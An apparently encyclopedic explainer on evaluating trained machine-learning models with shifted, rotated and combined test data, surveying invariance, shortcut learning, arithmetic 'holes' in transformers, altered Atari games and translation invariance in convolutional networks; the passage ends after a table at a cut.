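# Testing trained models on shifted, rotated and combined data to see whether they learned a rule

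## How the test works

Testing on transformed data is a way to find out what a machine-learning model learned from its training examples. The tester changes the test examples by a known operation, such as moving every image a few pixels to the left or turning it upside down, and counts how many the trained model still gets right. A *rule* is a mapping that gives the right answer for every case in a stated domain, including cases unlike the training examples. If the task's rule also holds for the changed examples, a model that learned it should do about as well as before. When accuracy falls, the usual explanation is that the model learned a *local pattern*, a regularity that holds only near the training examples or only at the positions and orientations they occupied.

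Researchers largely agree on how to run such a test but disagree about what a failure shows. Some take it as evidence that the model learned a local pattern rather than the rule, some attribute it to gaps in the training data, and others doubt that scores alone can settle the question. Much of this disagreement depends on details of the test's set-up.

### Training and the held-out test

The model being tested is a function *f* with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It takes an input *x*, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output *f*(*x*), such as the label "cat". During training, a program runs the model on a set of examples *D* with known correct answers, measures how far its outputs are from those answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. When training stops, the developer can freeze the weights so that later tests don't change them. A transformed-data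 test needs frozen weights because a model that kept adjusting could learn the shifted examples during the test, and its score would then partly measure how fast it learns.

In ordinary evaluation, researchers split the available data at random, train a model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. The held-out part contains new examples of the same kind as the training data, so the test can reveal *overfitting*, which means fitting the training examples so closely that accuracy on such new examples suffers. It cannot reveal that a model uses a shortcut instead of the rule if the shortcut works equally well on both parts.

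In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and location. At least three procedures would have worked on images with the original arrangement: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The training images didn't favor any of these procedures, so only test images that separate the cues can show which one the network used.

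### From the original test set to the transformed one

The transformed-data test pulls the cues apart on purpose, by an operation the tester controls. Train *f* on *D* and freeze it. Take a set *T* of new examples, each a pair of an input *x* and a correct answer *y*; this is the *original test set*. Choose a transformation *g* and apply it to every input, adjusting the correct answers where the transformation calls for it. The result is the *transformed test set*, *gT*. Then, with no further training, compare two numbers:

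- accuracy on *T*: the share of examples for which *f*(*x*) = *y*
- accuracy on *gT*: the share of examples for which *f*(*gx*) = *gy*

In classification, the transformed label *gy* is normally the same as the original label *y*, because a shifted image of a cat still shows a cat. The result of the test is the drop in score from the original set to the transformed set. A model that scores badly on both sets never learned the task, so transforming the data reveals little about it.

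Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small experiment of this kind. Each image is a 16-by-16 grid containing either a plus sign or a circle. The shapes are near the center in the training images and near the corners in the test images. A fully connected network, which has separate weights for every pixel, scores 100% on the training images and 73.3% on the test images. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, scores 100% on both. The 73.3% is almost halfway between chance and a perfect score, so Birchfield understates it by calling it little better than a coin flip, and it is not obvious what the network has learned. Birchfield compares this score with accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new shapes near the center would have been a better baseline, because some of the gap could be due to overfitting.

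The cleanest comparison uses the same examples in both sets. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes models that predict how a block moves when pushed. Training covered one quadrant of directions, from 0 to 90 degrees. The researchers then rotated one held-out set into each quadrant, so that only the orientation changed and the difficulty stayed fixed. An ordinary network's relative error rose from 0.0166 in the trained quadrant to 0.0713 in the next. If the researchers had collected new examples for each quadrant, the increase could have come from harder examples instead of the rotation.

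Rotating the answers along with the inputs was valid there because the physics does not depend on direction, which the researchers checked. In open space, rotating the push rotated the motion to within about 0.00002 pixels. When the block hit a wall, the same comparison was off by 11.7 pixels, because the walls do not rotate with the block. Testing on many wall collisions would have counted correct predictions as errors. Handwritten digits pose a milder version of this problem. Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO*, rotated digits through every angle and found that a network trained on upright ones classified a 6 rotated by 170 degrees as a 9, and a rotated 9 as a 6. Many people would do the same. Before counting a mismatch as the model's error, the tester has to establish that the rule still gives the stated answer for *gx*.

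Zhao and colleagues also recommend testing more than a single *g*. They plot accuracy along an example's whole *orbit*, the mathematical term for all the versions of it that a set of transformations can produce, such as a digit at every angle. The plot shows where each model fails, and two models with the same average accuracy can fail at quite different points on the orbit.

### Invariance and equivariance

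Two properties describe what a model ought to do when its input changes. A model has *invariance* to *g* if its output stays the same:

*f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*)

A digit classifier that outputs "4" for an image and still outputs "4" after the image moves two pixels to the right is invariant to that shift. A model has *equivariance* to *g* if its output changes in step with the input:

*f*(*gx*) = *g* *f*(*x*)

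Zhao and colleagues give the example of an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds. If an object moves five pixels to the right, its box should too. Invariance would be a fault in a detector, because the box would stay in place when the object moved.

The correct output may change by a different operation from the input. If a model is meant to rotate a picture a quarter turn counterclockwise about its center, shifting the input three pixels to the right should shift the output three pixels up. The general condition is *f*(*gx*) = *g*′ *f*(*x*), where *g* is the change to the input and *g*′ is the corresponding change to the output. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) uses the name "same-equivariance" for the stricter case in which the two operations are the same. Invariance is the special case in which *g*′ leaves the output unchanged, as *Group Equivariant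 Convolutional Networks* (2016) notes.

Neither property implies that the model is right. A classifier that outputs "4" for every image is invariant to every transformation, but useless. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare the model's output on *gx* with the transformed correct answer, and don't use its output on *x*. For detectors and similar models, they offer a substitute for the correct answer when the data has no labels. They run the model on every transformed version of an input, undo the transformation on each output, and use the average as the reference. This measures only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other, so a detector that draws every box ten pixels too low would pass.

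Some networks have these properties by design, whatever data they train on. This *built-in invariance* (or built-in equivariance) explains Birchfield's perfect score in the corners. Sliding one filter across an image makes the layer equivariant, apart from effects at the border. When the plus sign moves two pixels, the filter's response also moves two pixels. A final step called global pooling then keeps only each filter's strongest response and discards its location, so the output depends on which shapes are present and hardly at all on where they are.

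The idea goes back to *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), which presented a network for recognizing patterns regardless of position. Fukushima's earlier design, the cognitron, had treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. The neocognitron arranged its cells in planes, and all the cells in a plane detected the same feature, each at a different position. When training strengthened one cell's connections, it strengthened those of every other cell in the plane equally, so a feature learned in one position could be detected in any other. Cells in the next layer responded if any of several neighboring cells did, so small shifts had little effect on the response. After three such stages, each cell in the last layer received signals from the whole input.

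Fukushima trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, showing each one 20 times, and reported that shifts in position did not affect the final layer at all. This differs slightly from the modern test because the digits also appeared at random positions during training, so the results do not show how the network would handle positions it had not seen in training. Fukushima noted in a footnote that fixed positions would have made training easier. His case for position-independent recognition rests more on the network's wiring than on its scores.

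Built-in invariance also covers only the transformations the designer had in mind. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that adding global average pooling, which is similar to the pooling in Birchfield's network, made convolutional networks much more robust to shifts but did little to help with rotation or changes of scale. The same frozen model can therefore score perfectly on shifted images and poorly on rotated ones.

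### Transforming the input and asking for a transformation

This test is easy to confuse with a second kind of experiment that is also described with words like "rotation" and "translation". In the design described so far, the tester rotates the digits, but the model still has to classify them and the right answers stay the same. In the second kind, the model's task is to perform the transformation itself, such as receiving a shape and outputting it rotated.

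Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2025), in *COGITAO*, built a generator for tasks of the second kind. Each example is a grid with colored objects on it, and the model must produce a new grid in which the objects have undergone a stated operation, drawn from a list of 28 that includes moving, rotating and mirroring. In many of the experiments a short code tells the model which operation to perform. Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional-ARC*, leave out the code. Their model sees pairs of grids, before and after, and has to work out from them that, for instance, every L-shaped object moves down one cell. Then it must draw the correct result for a new grid. (Both projects mainly study new combinations of operations, a separate question about composing tasks.)

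A model that passes a test of one design may still fail the other. A network with global pooling can pass a shift test because it discards position, but for the same reason it could not draw a shifted copy of anything. A model might also rotate any shape on request and still fail to recognize an upside-down 4. A classifier fails on rotated digits because its output depends on something that should not matter, whereas a model that fails to output a rotated shape may have misread the instruction or be unable to carry out the operation. Under strict scoring, one wrong cell in the output is also enough to fail.

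A single experiment can also combine the two designs. In one of their settings, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues train a model to perform a fixed operation on grids with 10 to 15 cells per side, then test it on grids with 16 to 20. The operation is the task, and the grid size serves as *g*.

### An example with eight cells

An example small enough to work by hand shows what the scores can and cannot reveal. A strip has eight cells, numbered 1 to 8 from left to right, with two black and the rest white. The rule is "the black cells touch". Training uses all six possible pairs of black cells within cells 1 to 4. The black cells touch in (1,2), (2,3) and (3,4), but not in (1,3), (1,4) or (2,4).

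Two learners can get all six training pairs right in different ways. The *rule learner* subtracts one black cell's number from the other's and outputs "touching" when the difference is one. The *template learner* has stored the three touching pairs from cells 1 to 4, and outputs "touching" for those and "apart" for every other pair. The six training pairs are the only pairs in the region, so they also have to serve as the original test set here. A real test would hold some examples back.

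Shifting every pair four cells to the right turns the touching pairs into (5,6), (6,7) and (7,8), and the others into (5,7), (5,8) and (6,8). The template learner has stored none of these pairs, so it outputs "apart" for all six and gets three right, a score of 50%. Reversing the strip instead, so that cell 1 becomes cell 8, cell 2 becomes cell 7, and so on, also moves the six original pairs into cells 5 to 8, and the template learner again scores 50%.

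The combined test reverses the strip and then shifts the result four cells to the left. Cell 1 moves to cell 8 and then to cell 4. In general, cell *i* ends at cell 5 − *i*, so the pair (1,2) becomes (3,4) and (1,3) becomes (2,4). Every pair lands back inside cells 1 to 4, so the template learner scores 100%.

| Transformation | Number of transformations | Cells where the pairs land | Pairs already seen in training | Rule learner | Template learner |
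|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1–4 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Shift by one | 1 | 2–5 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 83% |
| Shift by two | 1 | 3–6 | 1 of 6 | 100% | 67% |
| Shift by four | 1 | 5–8 | 0 of 6 | 100% | 50% |
| Reversal | 1 | 5–8 | 0 of 6 | 100% | 50% |
| Reversal, then shift back by four | 2 | 1–4 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 100% |

The template learner's score depends on how far the transformed pairs are from the training data. The number of transformations predicts the score poorly. Either transformation alone cut the score to half, but applying both in a row left it perfect. Before combining transformations to make a test harder, it helps to check how far the resulting examples are from the training data.

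Real models show the same dependence on distance. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) reports that an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits was most accurate at the transformations covered in training, and that its accuracy fell sharply further out, forming a bell-shaped curve. In *An Exploratory Study into using Machine-Learning for Fast Step-by-step Emulation* (2026), which concerns simulations of clot removal after a stroke, a model called Erwin failed on an unseen rotation unless the training data contained a very similar one. The rotated digits of Zhao and colleagues also show an effect similar to the strip's return journey. For the digit 1, the network trained on upright images did well near 0 and 180 degrees and worse in between. A half turn is a bigger rotation than a quarter turn, but it brings a 1 back to nearly its original shape.

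The 50% in the table depends on the mix of test pairs. Half of the six pairs touch, so any learner that gives one fixed answer scores 50%. The whole strip has 28 possible pairs, of which only seven touch. On that larger set, the template learner would score 86%, and a learner that always output "apart" would score 75%. Transforming a balanced test set keeps it balanced, which is another reason to prefer transformed copies of the same examples to a fresh sample of all possible pairs.

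The test cannot distinguish between learners that give the same output for every input. A third learner, a *memorizer*, might store only the six training pairs with their answers and have no notion of touching, not even a local one. If it outputs "apart" for every pair not on its list, it agrees with the template learner on all 28 pairs, so no transformation will separate the two.

If the memorizer guesses at random instead, it still averages 50% after the shift by four, 50% after the reversal and 100% after both. Its scores differ from the template learner's only after partial shifts, and only slightly. After a shift by one, it averages 75% and the template learner gets 83%, a difference of half a pair out of six.

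Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, contrast rule-based learners, which decide using as few features as they need, with exemplar-based learners, which decide by similarity to stored examples. The pair (5,6) shares no black cell with any training pair. If similarity means shared black cells, an exemplar-based learner has no reason to favor either answer, so it also averages 50% in the far half of the strip. A score of 50% after the four-cell shift therefore rules out the rule learner, but leaves open whether the model stored a template, memorized six examples or decided by similarity.

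## The view that failure reveals a local pattern

On this view, a model that fails on transformed data never learned the rule, and its correct answers on the original test set most likely came from a local pattern. A failure can show that the model didn't learn the rule without showing what it learned instead. To establish that it learned a local pattern, researchers also have to show that its errors grow with distance from the training data, or that it follows a cue that happened to work during training.

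### Why training might miss the rule

Researchers had reason to expect such failures early on. In *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*, Denker, Schwartz and colleagues (1987) defined memorization, generalization and rule extraction separately, so that claims about what networks had achieved would be precise.

They also reported that a network with more resources than a task needs does not settle on the solutions people seem to prefer, which are symmetric and local. For the eight-cell strip, a solution of that kind would check every pair of neighboring cells in the same way. It is local because each check involves only two cells, and symmetric because the same check applies everywhere. (A local *pattern* is nearly the opposite, since it works in only one part of the strip.)

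The training data do little to favor such a solution. They fix the answers for only six of the strip's 28 pairs. There are 2²² (about 4.2 million) ways to fill in the other 22, all of which fit the training data perfectly, but only one matches the rule. A very small network can represent few of these possibilities, while a large one can represent many.

Denker and colleagues also found that the training method most networks still use, then called the generalized delta method, usually failed to keep a network at a symmetric solution after its weights were disturbed. They addressed this by programming a preference for chosen symmetries into the network. Still, training does not pick at random from all the solutions that fit the data, so we cannot predict which one a given network will reach by counting them.

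### Copying a digit that never changed

In 1998, the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a test in which a network receives a binary number and has to output the same number. The training numbers are all even, so they end in 0, and the test numbers are all odd, so they end in 1. Marcus reported that people usually copy the odd numbers without trouble, but ordinary networks do not.

The task is so small that one can trace the failure to individual weights. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran a version with five digits, in which five inputs connect directly to five outputs. After each pass through the data, the training program changes every weight by an amount proportional to

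*δ* × *x*

summed over the examples, where *x* is the input at one end of the connection and *δ* measures the error of the output at the other end. The fifth input is 0 in every even number, so for its connections the product is always 0. Those weights keep the random values they started with. Meanwhile the fifth output learns to stay off, because 0 is always its correct answer. When an odd number arrives, the only connection that could switch the fifth output on is one that training never touched.

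Over 100 training runs, this network copied all the even numbers correctly but only 12% of the odd ones. It probably got that 12% right by luck, since in some runs the untouched weights will have started at useful values.

Mitchell and Bowers then replaced the network with a convolutional one, which copied 100% of the odd numbers. This network shares its weights across positions, so what it learns about 1s in the first four positions also applies to the fifth. They used a similar approach for a second task from Marcus's work, in which a network has to tell three-syllable sequences like "ga ti ga" from ones like "ga ti ti" when all the test syllables are new.

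This reply refutes the general claim that neural networks cannot generalize to features they never saw in training, but it is much weaker evidence against the view that failure reveals a local pattern. The convolutional network can compute only some of the functions that the ordinary one can, and Mitchell and Bowers chose this restriction because it matches the task. The rule therefore came partly from the designers, much as Denker and colleagues had recommended. The ordinary network, trained on the same data without the restriction, did not learn to copy.

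More recent language models show similar gaps. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, solved unseen single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 perfectly, but its accuracy was 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction when inputs ranged from 0 to 19. The closest parallel to Marcus's test is *Nothing from Something* (2026), in which models built like GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned arithmetic with positive single digits but failed to generalize to zero. Earlier training on ordinary text did not prevent the failure, although it roughly halved the number of examples with zero that a model needed to reach a given accuracy.

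### Telling rules from similarity

A model that fails on an unseen feature may be deciding by similarity to its training examples, or the new feature may be disrupting it. Dasgupta and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these explanations. In their illustration, objects vary in shape and color, and color alone determines whether an object is a "dax" (green) or a "fep" (purple). Only the training examples change, while the test object is always a green circle, so the correct answer is always "dax".

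| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner's answer | Exemplar-based learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Depends on which feature it favors | Depends on which feature it favors |
| Zero-shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | Undecided |

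Under partial exposure, a rule-based learner can infer that shape is irrelevant, because feps come in both shapes. For an exemplar-based learner, the green circle is equally similar to both categories, because it matches one dax in color and one fep in shape.

The zero-shot condition, in which the learner sees no circles during training, is the control. A low score after partial exposure could also mean that the learner never learned to use color, or that circles confuse it. If so, it should do badly in the zero-shot condition too. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure exemplar bias as accuracy after zero-shot training minus accuracy after partial exposure. The cue-conflict condition checks whether the learner finds one feature easier than the other.

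The first tests of the method used points in a plane and models whose behavior was already understood. Linear logistic regression, which draws a single straight boundary, scored the same in both conditions, as a rule-based learner should. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to stored points, showed a large gap, and the gap grew when only very close points counted as similar. Small neural networks fell in between, with wider networks closer to the Gaussian processes.

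On real data the networks looked clearly exemplar-based. One task was to judge whether movie reviews were positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. A recurrent network, which reads text word by word, scored 84% on reviews containing "film" when it had never seen the word in training. When the training reviews with "film" all had the opposite sentiment from the test reviews, it scored 30.1%. A learner relying on two equal but conflicting similarities would score about 50%. The cue-conflict score of 19.7% suggests that the network scored lower because it learned the word much more easily than the sentiment.

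Dasgupta and colleagues trained residual networks, a common design for image recognition, on photographs of celebrities. They used networks of many sizes and six pairs of attributes. Some exemplar bias remained even after they allowed for one attribute being easier than the other, and the size of the network made no difference. In one case, a small network had to recognize blond men as men without having seen any. It got 60% right when its training data included blond women and 75% when the researchers left those photographs out. The photographs of blond women were correctly labeled, and the boundary the network would have learned without them could have classified them too, so a learner with the rule would have had no reason to change it.

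The drop might be due only to a misleading correlation between hair color and sex, created by the blond women. Dasgupta and colleagues respond that other training sets with an equally strong correlation did not cause the same drop. But those sets included some examples of the combination being tested, which weakens this argument.

### Holes in arithmetic

Arithmetic allows a more direct test, because researchers can list every case in a limited domain and choose exactly which ones to remove from the training data. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* to study how transformers do sums. They define a model as reasoning from cases if it fails on a question when the training examples near that question are removed. They define it as reasoning by rule if its accuracy stays the same whichever examples are removed, as long as the remaining ones are enough to learn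 the rule.

Every sum *a* + *b*, with both numbers from 0 to 99, can be plotted as a point on a grid. Hu and colleagues cut a square out of the middle, where *a* and *b* are both from 40 to 60. They used those 441 sums as the test set and trained the model on all the others. This method, which they call *leave-square-out*, works much like a shift test because every sum in the square is a shifted copy of sums outside it. For example, adding 30 to the first number turns 20 + 50, which was in the training set, into 50 + 50, which was not, and raises the correct answer by 30.

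They applied the method to five tasks:

- ordinary addition
- addition modulo 113, in which totals start again from 0 when they reach 113
- addition in base 9
- the linear function *a* + 2*b* + 3
- word problems that give the number of heads and legs on a farm and ask how many chickens and rabbits there are

The main models were GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and GPT-2-medium, with 355 million. Both were already trained on ordinary text, and the researchers trained them further on each task.

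When Hu and colleagues split the data at random and trained on 70% of it, the models reached 100% accuracy on the rest in every task. When they instead removed the square from the training data, the models still did well near its edges but failed further in.

The amount of training data cannot explain the hole. The models did worse in the leave-square-out test even though they trained on more than 95% of all the sums, compared with 70% in the random split. The two tests differed in where the missing sums lay. In a random split, the chance that all eight immediate neighbors of a test sum are missing from the training set is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000, so nearly all of the roughly 3,000 test sums have a close neighbor in training. In the middle of the left-out square, the nearest training example is about ten steps away.

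The errors also depended on distance, as they would if the model had learned a local pattern. GPT-2 scored 100% when the square was 10 wide, and its accuracy fell as the square grew. When Hu and colleagues moved the square, the hole moved with it. The hole remained when they extended the numbers to 499 and enlarged the square in proportion, and when they repeated some training examples so that every number appeared equally often.

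In another version, the models learned to write out column addition one digit at a time before giving the answer, which changed the shape of the region where they failed. They solved 42 + 43 but failed on 47 + 48, which requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. No training example contained that step, because every sum of two numbers in the forties lay inside the square left out of training. The models could learn 4 + 4 from the units column, but not 4 + 4 + 1, because nothing carries into the units column. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models repeated steps they had seen and could not adapt them.

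Hu and colleagues also tested a well-known counterexample. Earlier researchers had found that small transformers can solve modular addition by representing numbers as angles and combining them, which looks like a real rule. Such networks sometimes generalize only long after they have fitted their training data, which is called *grokking*. Hu and colleagues trained five networks with the same settings as one of those earlier studies but removed a square containing 8% of the sums, and all five networks had holes. A network may therefore find an elegant method when its training examples are spread evenly, but fail to find a fully general one when they are not.

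### Larger models and later replies

The results for larger models are more mixed. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights, on base-9 addition. The model showed holes when trained from scratch, but no clear hole when it had already been trained on ordinary text. The hole came back when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I. They take this to mean that the earlier training gave the model habits suited to familiar notation, not a general ability to learn rules.

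OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did better still. When Hu and colleagues removed a square 300 wide from a grid of 700 by 700, the model answered 97.5% of the sums inside it correctly, compared with almost 100% after a random split. They count the remaining errors as a sign of case-based reasoning and suggest that stronger models can draw on more distant cases. That makes their account hard to refute, because any success could then be attributed to a more distant case. A model this accurate up to 150 steps from the nearest training example is not relying on close neighbors in the way GPT-2 seemed to. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones do arithmetic.

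In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the leave-square-out test with OLMo-1B, an open language model with 1.1 billion weights. OLMo-1B had the same kind of hole on modular addition and on the linear function, with accuracy close to zero inside. Their own model, FANformer, had no obvious hole on either task. It adds sine and cosine functions to the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. Dong and colleagues conclude that FANformer has a stronger tendency to learn rules. But its designers had supplied part of the solution, as with the convolutional network that copied odd numbers, because repeating functions suit these tasks unusually well. Modular sums start again from 0, and the last digit of an ordinary sum repeats every ten.

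A sudden failure can also suggest that a model hasn't learned a rule. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that a model that had learned addition should get gradually worse on longer numbers, as small errors add up. If it got each digit right 99% of the time, for example, it would get about 90% of ten-digit answers and 82% of twenty-digit answers right. The models they tested were nearly perfect on numbers as long as those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably, but accuracy still collapsed beyond that range.

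Gray (2026) offers another explanation in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*: transformers may fail on longer inputs because of how they represent position and sequence structure, not because of a general inability to compute rules. Some transformers learn a separate set of numbers for each position, so positions beyond the training length get no training, like the last digit in Marcus's test.

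Gray also built a case in which copying the most similar training examples gives the wrong answer. The task is to predict how a row of black and white cells changes step by step. At each step, a cell becomes black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbors are black, and white otherwise. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and Gray hid the correct result for one of them throughout training. Changing any single cell reverses the result, so the three patterns most like the hidden one all have the opposite result.

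A small transformer could still work out the hidden result, because a wrong guess there caused errors in later predictions that did count in training. With short training, 8 of 80 runs recovered it. With longer training on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 did. All ten runs succeeded on a more complex rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, although the proof that similarity must fail does not cover that rule. None of the ten runs succeeded when the model had to predict only one step ahead.

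Transformers are not limited to local patterns. The same design, trained on the same kind of data from a different random start, may or may not find the rule. A failed test is therefore evidence about that trained model, but only weak evidence about what similar models could learn.

### Altered games

Programs that learn to play video games by trial and error are a less artificial example. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They then changed the layout without retraining the agents. Just moving the paddle from its usual place made a standard agent that learned from the screen image play badly, even though the rules for the ball's movement and scoring were the same.

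Kansky and colleagues' own system could play the altered versions. It received a list of objects from a separate vision system and learned how each object affects nearby objects, wherever they are on the screen. This design made what it learned less dependent on position from the start.

A drop in score on an altered game may only mean that it is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making games easier, or at least no harder for people. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Space Invaders, they moved the player's shields by one or three pixels, which people often do not notice. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. Across 17 games, every type of agent did significantly worse on the altered versions overall.

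In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents learn to use the opponent's paddle to decide where to move. In one altered version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels toward the agent. This should make no difference to a player watching the ball, but an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle can no longer use it to locate the ball. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent would not have exposed the problem, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

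Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people to check that the changes did not make the games harder. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version. The players adapted far better than the agents. They already knew about balls, cars and roads from everyday life, so the comparison is a good check on difficulty but a less fair test of how well people and agents learn.

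Some agents' scores dropped more than others. SCoBots, a type of object-based agent, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. IMPALA, which uses a more complex network than the other image-based agents, still averaged above expert human scores on the altered games. A drop in score shows that part of an agent's strategy depended on the original version of the game, but not that all of it did.

### What the argument assumes

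A failure shows that a model missed the rule only if the training data made the rule learnable. Marcus's even numbers fit "copy every digit" and "copy the first four digits, then write 0" equally well. People choose the first rule because they see the digits as the same kind of thing in every position. Mitchell and Bowers point out that people would also find the task much harder if each position used its own arbitrary symbols in a scrambled order. An ordinary network starts out in roughly that situation.

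The arithmetic tests face a similar difficulty. Hu and colleagues accept that even a rule-based learner must memorize some basic facts, such as single-digit sums, and that the training data must include them. But in the tests where models wrote out their working, the training data lacked 4 + 4 + 1. A model that could compute 4 + 4 = 8 and 8 + 1 = 9 could have combined the two, so the failure still reveals a limit, though one closer to a missing fact than the word "hole" suggests.

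Gray shows how to check this assumption in advance, by treating the visible training data as a set of equations and testing whether they determine the hidden result. One step of data never determined it, and two steps always did. A model that fails with one step of data therefore lacked the necessary information, while for a model that fails with two steps, the information was in the data but training did not extract it.

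The argument also assumes that the test changed nothing else that matters. Inputs above 9 have two digits, so a model trained on single-digit problems has to read a new format as well as add larger numbers. Hu and colleagues avoided this by testing only with symbols that had appeared in training. The altered games are more open to this objection. Freezing the opponent in Pong removes the cue the agent relied on, but it also produces scenes the agent has never encountered, and either could lower its score. Dasgupta and colleagues' zero-shot condition suggests controlling for this with an equally unfamiliar change to the screen that leaves the opponent following the ball.

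## The view that failure reveals gaps in the training data

On this view, failure on transformed data shows what the training data left out and does not necessarily reflect a limit of the network. For example, if every handwritten 7 in the training images sits at the left edge, the images contain no evidence that a 7 can appear elsewhere.

The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that change only the data and keep the network and training method the same. If an ordinary network fails after training on one dataset but succeeds after training on a more varied one, it was able to learn the rule. More data of the same kind may not help. Hu and colleagues' arithmetic models failed where the training data had a gap, which fits both this view and its rival.

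### Objects trained in one place

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested whether convolutional networks can learn an object in one place and then recognize it anywhere in the image. They call this ability *online* invariance. A network that recognizes dogs anywhere in an image because it saw many dogs in all those places during training has only *trained* invariance. Developers often shift training images at random, so trained invariance alone can produce a good score on shifted photographs.

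Biscione and Bowers shrank each item to 50 by 50 pixels and placed it at the middle of the left edge of a black 224 by 224 pixel canvas. They trained each network until it classified at least 95% of the items correctly there, then tested it on the same items across the whole canvas. Reusing the training items is unusual, but it prevents overfitting from affecting the result, since only the position changes. They used five sets of items, from handwritten digits to images of three-dimensional objects, and seven networks. Two of the networks had modifications meant to make them less sensitive to shifts.

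Without pretraining, only DenseNet-121 was consistently accurate across the canvas, though less so on some sets. AlexNet and VGG16, two older designs, scored at chance on every set. The two modified networks did slightly better than the design they were based on.

Birchfield's convolutional network, which scored perfectly on shapes in the corners, had global pooling, whereas the last layers of AlexNet and VGG16 have separate weights for each position. Many networks also skip some positions to save computation, so a small shift can change which responses reach the next layer. When Biscione and Bowers added global average pooling to VGG16, its accuracy across the canvas was about 98%. Yet ResNet-50, which already has this kind of pooling, did poorly, with good and bad positions alternating in a checkerboard pattern. Biscione and Bowers could not say for certain why pooling was enough for VGG16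 but not ResNet-50, or why DenseNet-121 succeeded.

They then repeated the test with networks that had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Every network did better at unseen positions than the same design without that training. On handwritten letters, VGG16's accuracy rose from about 5%, close to the chance level of 3.8%, to 84%.

Photographs look nothing like handwritten letters, so the network must have carried over something fairly general. Biscione and Bowers suspected that it came from random cropping, a standard step in ImageNet training that cuts a different piece out of a photograph each time, which moves the objects around. To test this, they replaced the photographs with simple items at random positions. They trained a VGG16 network first on letters all over the canvas and then on digits at the left edge only. The network recognized 96.8% of the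 digits across the whole canvas.

Training on complicated items usually helped networks with simpler ones later, but training on simple items helped much less with complicated ones. The simplest set had a single picture for each of its ten classes, and networks trained on it first did poorly on all the other sets.

### Why seeing every place is not enough

Training on freely moving letters has two effects. The weights that handle each part of the canvas get some training, and a letter's position gives no clue to its identity, because every letter appears in every part. The improvement might come from the first effect alone. A network trained only on letters at the left edge might fail elsewhere just because training never updated the relevant weights, as in Marcus's copying task.

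As a control, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine equal squares and assigned two different letters to each, 18 in all. Each letter could appear anywhere in its own square but not in the others. The training images therefore had letters in every part of the canvas, though no single letter appeared throughout it.

When Biscione and Bowers tested the network on all 18 letters at all positions, it recognized each letter only in its own square. Since a square is a ninth of the canvas, a network that does this gets about 11% right overall. They also retrained it on digits at the left edge, as they had with the network that learned freely moving letters. Unlike that network, it did not recognize the digits elsewhere.

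A network can therefore be trained on letters in every location without learning that location does not matter. To learn that, it needs examples in which the location changes and the right answer stays the same. The nine squares supplied such examples only for small movements, because no letter appeared in more than one square.

The control withholds the useful examples, but it also rewards the network for using position, because knowing the square narrows 18 possible letters to two. The network may have failed because the training data contained no evidence for the rule, or because the data supported a competing one. In other experiments that help separate these explanations, Biscione and Bowers again trained VGG16 on letters but treated the upper-right quarter of the canvas differently from the rest.

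| Letters in the upper-right quarter | Letters in the rest of the canvas | Result at positions where a letter had not appeared |
|---|---|---|
| None | A to Z | Partial recognition, varying by letter |
| T to Z | A to S | No recognition |
| A to Z | A only, A to J, A to T, or A to Y | No recognition of the remaining letters |

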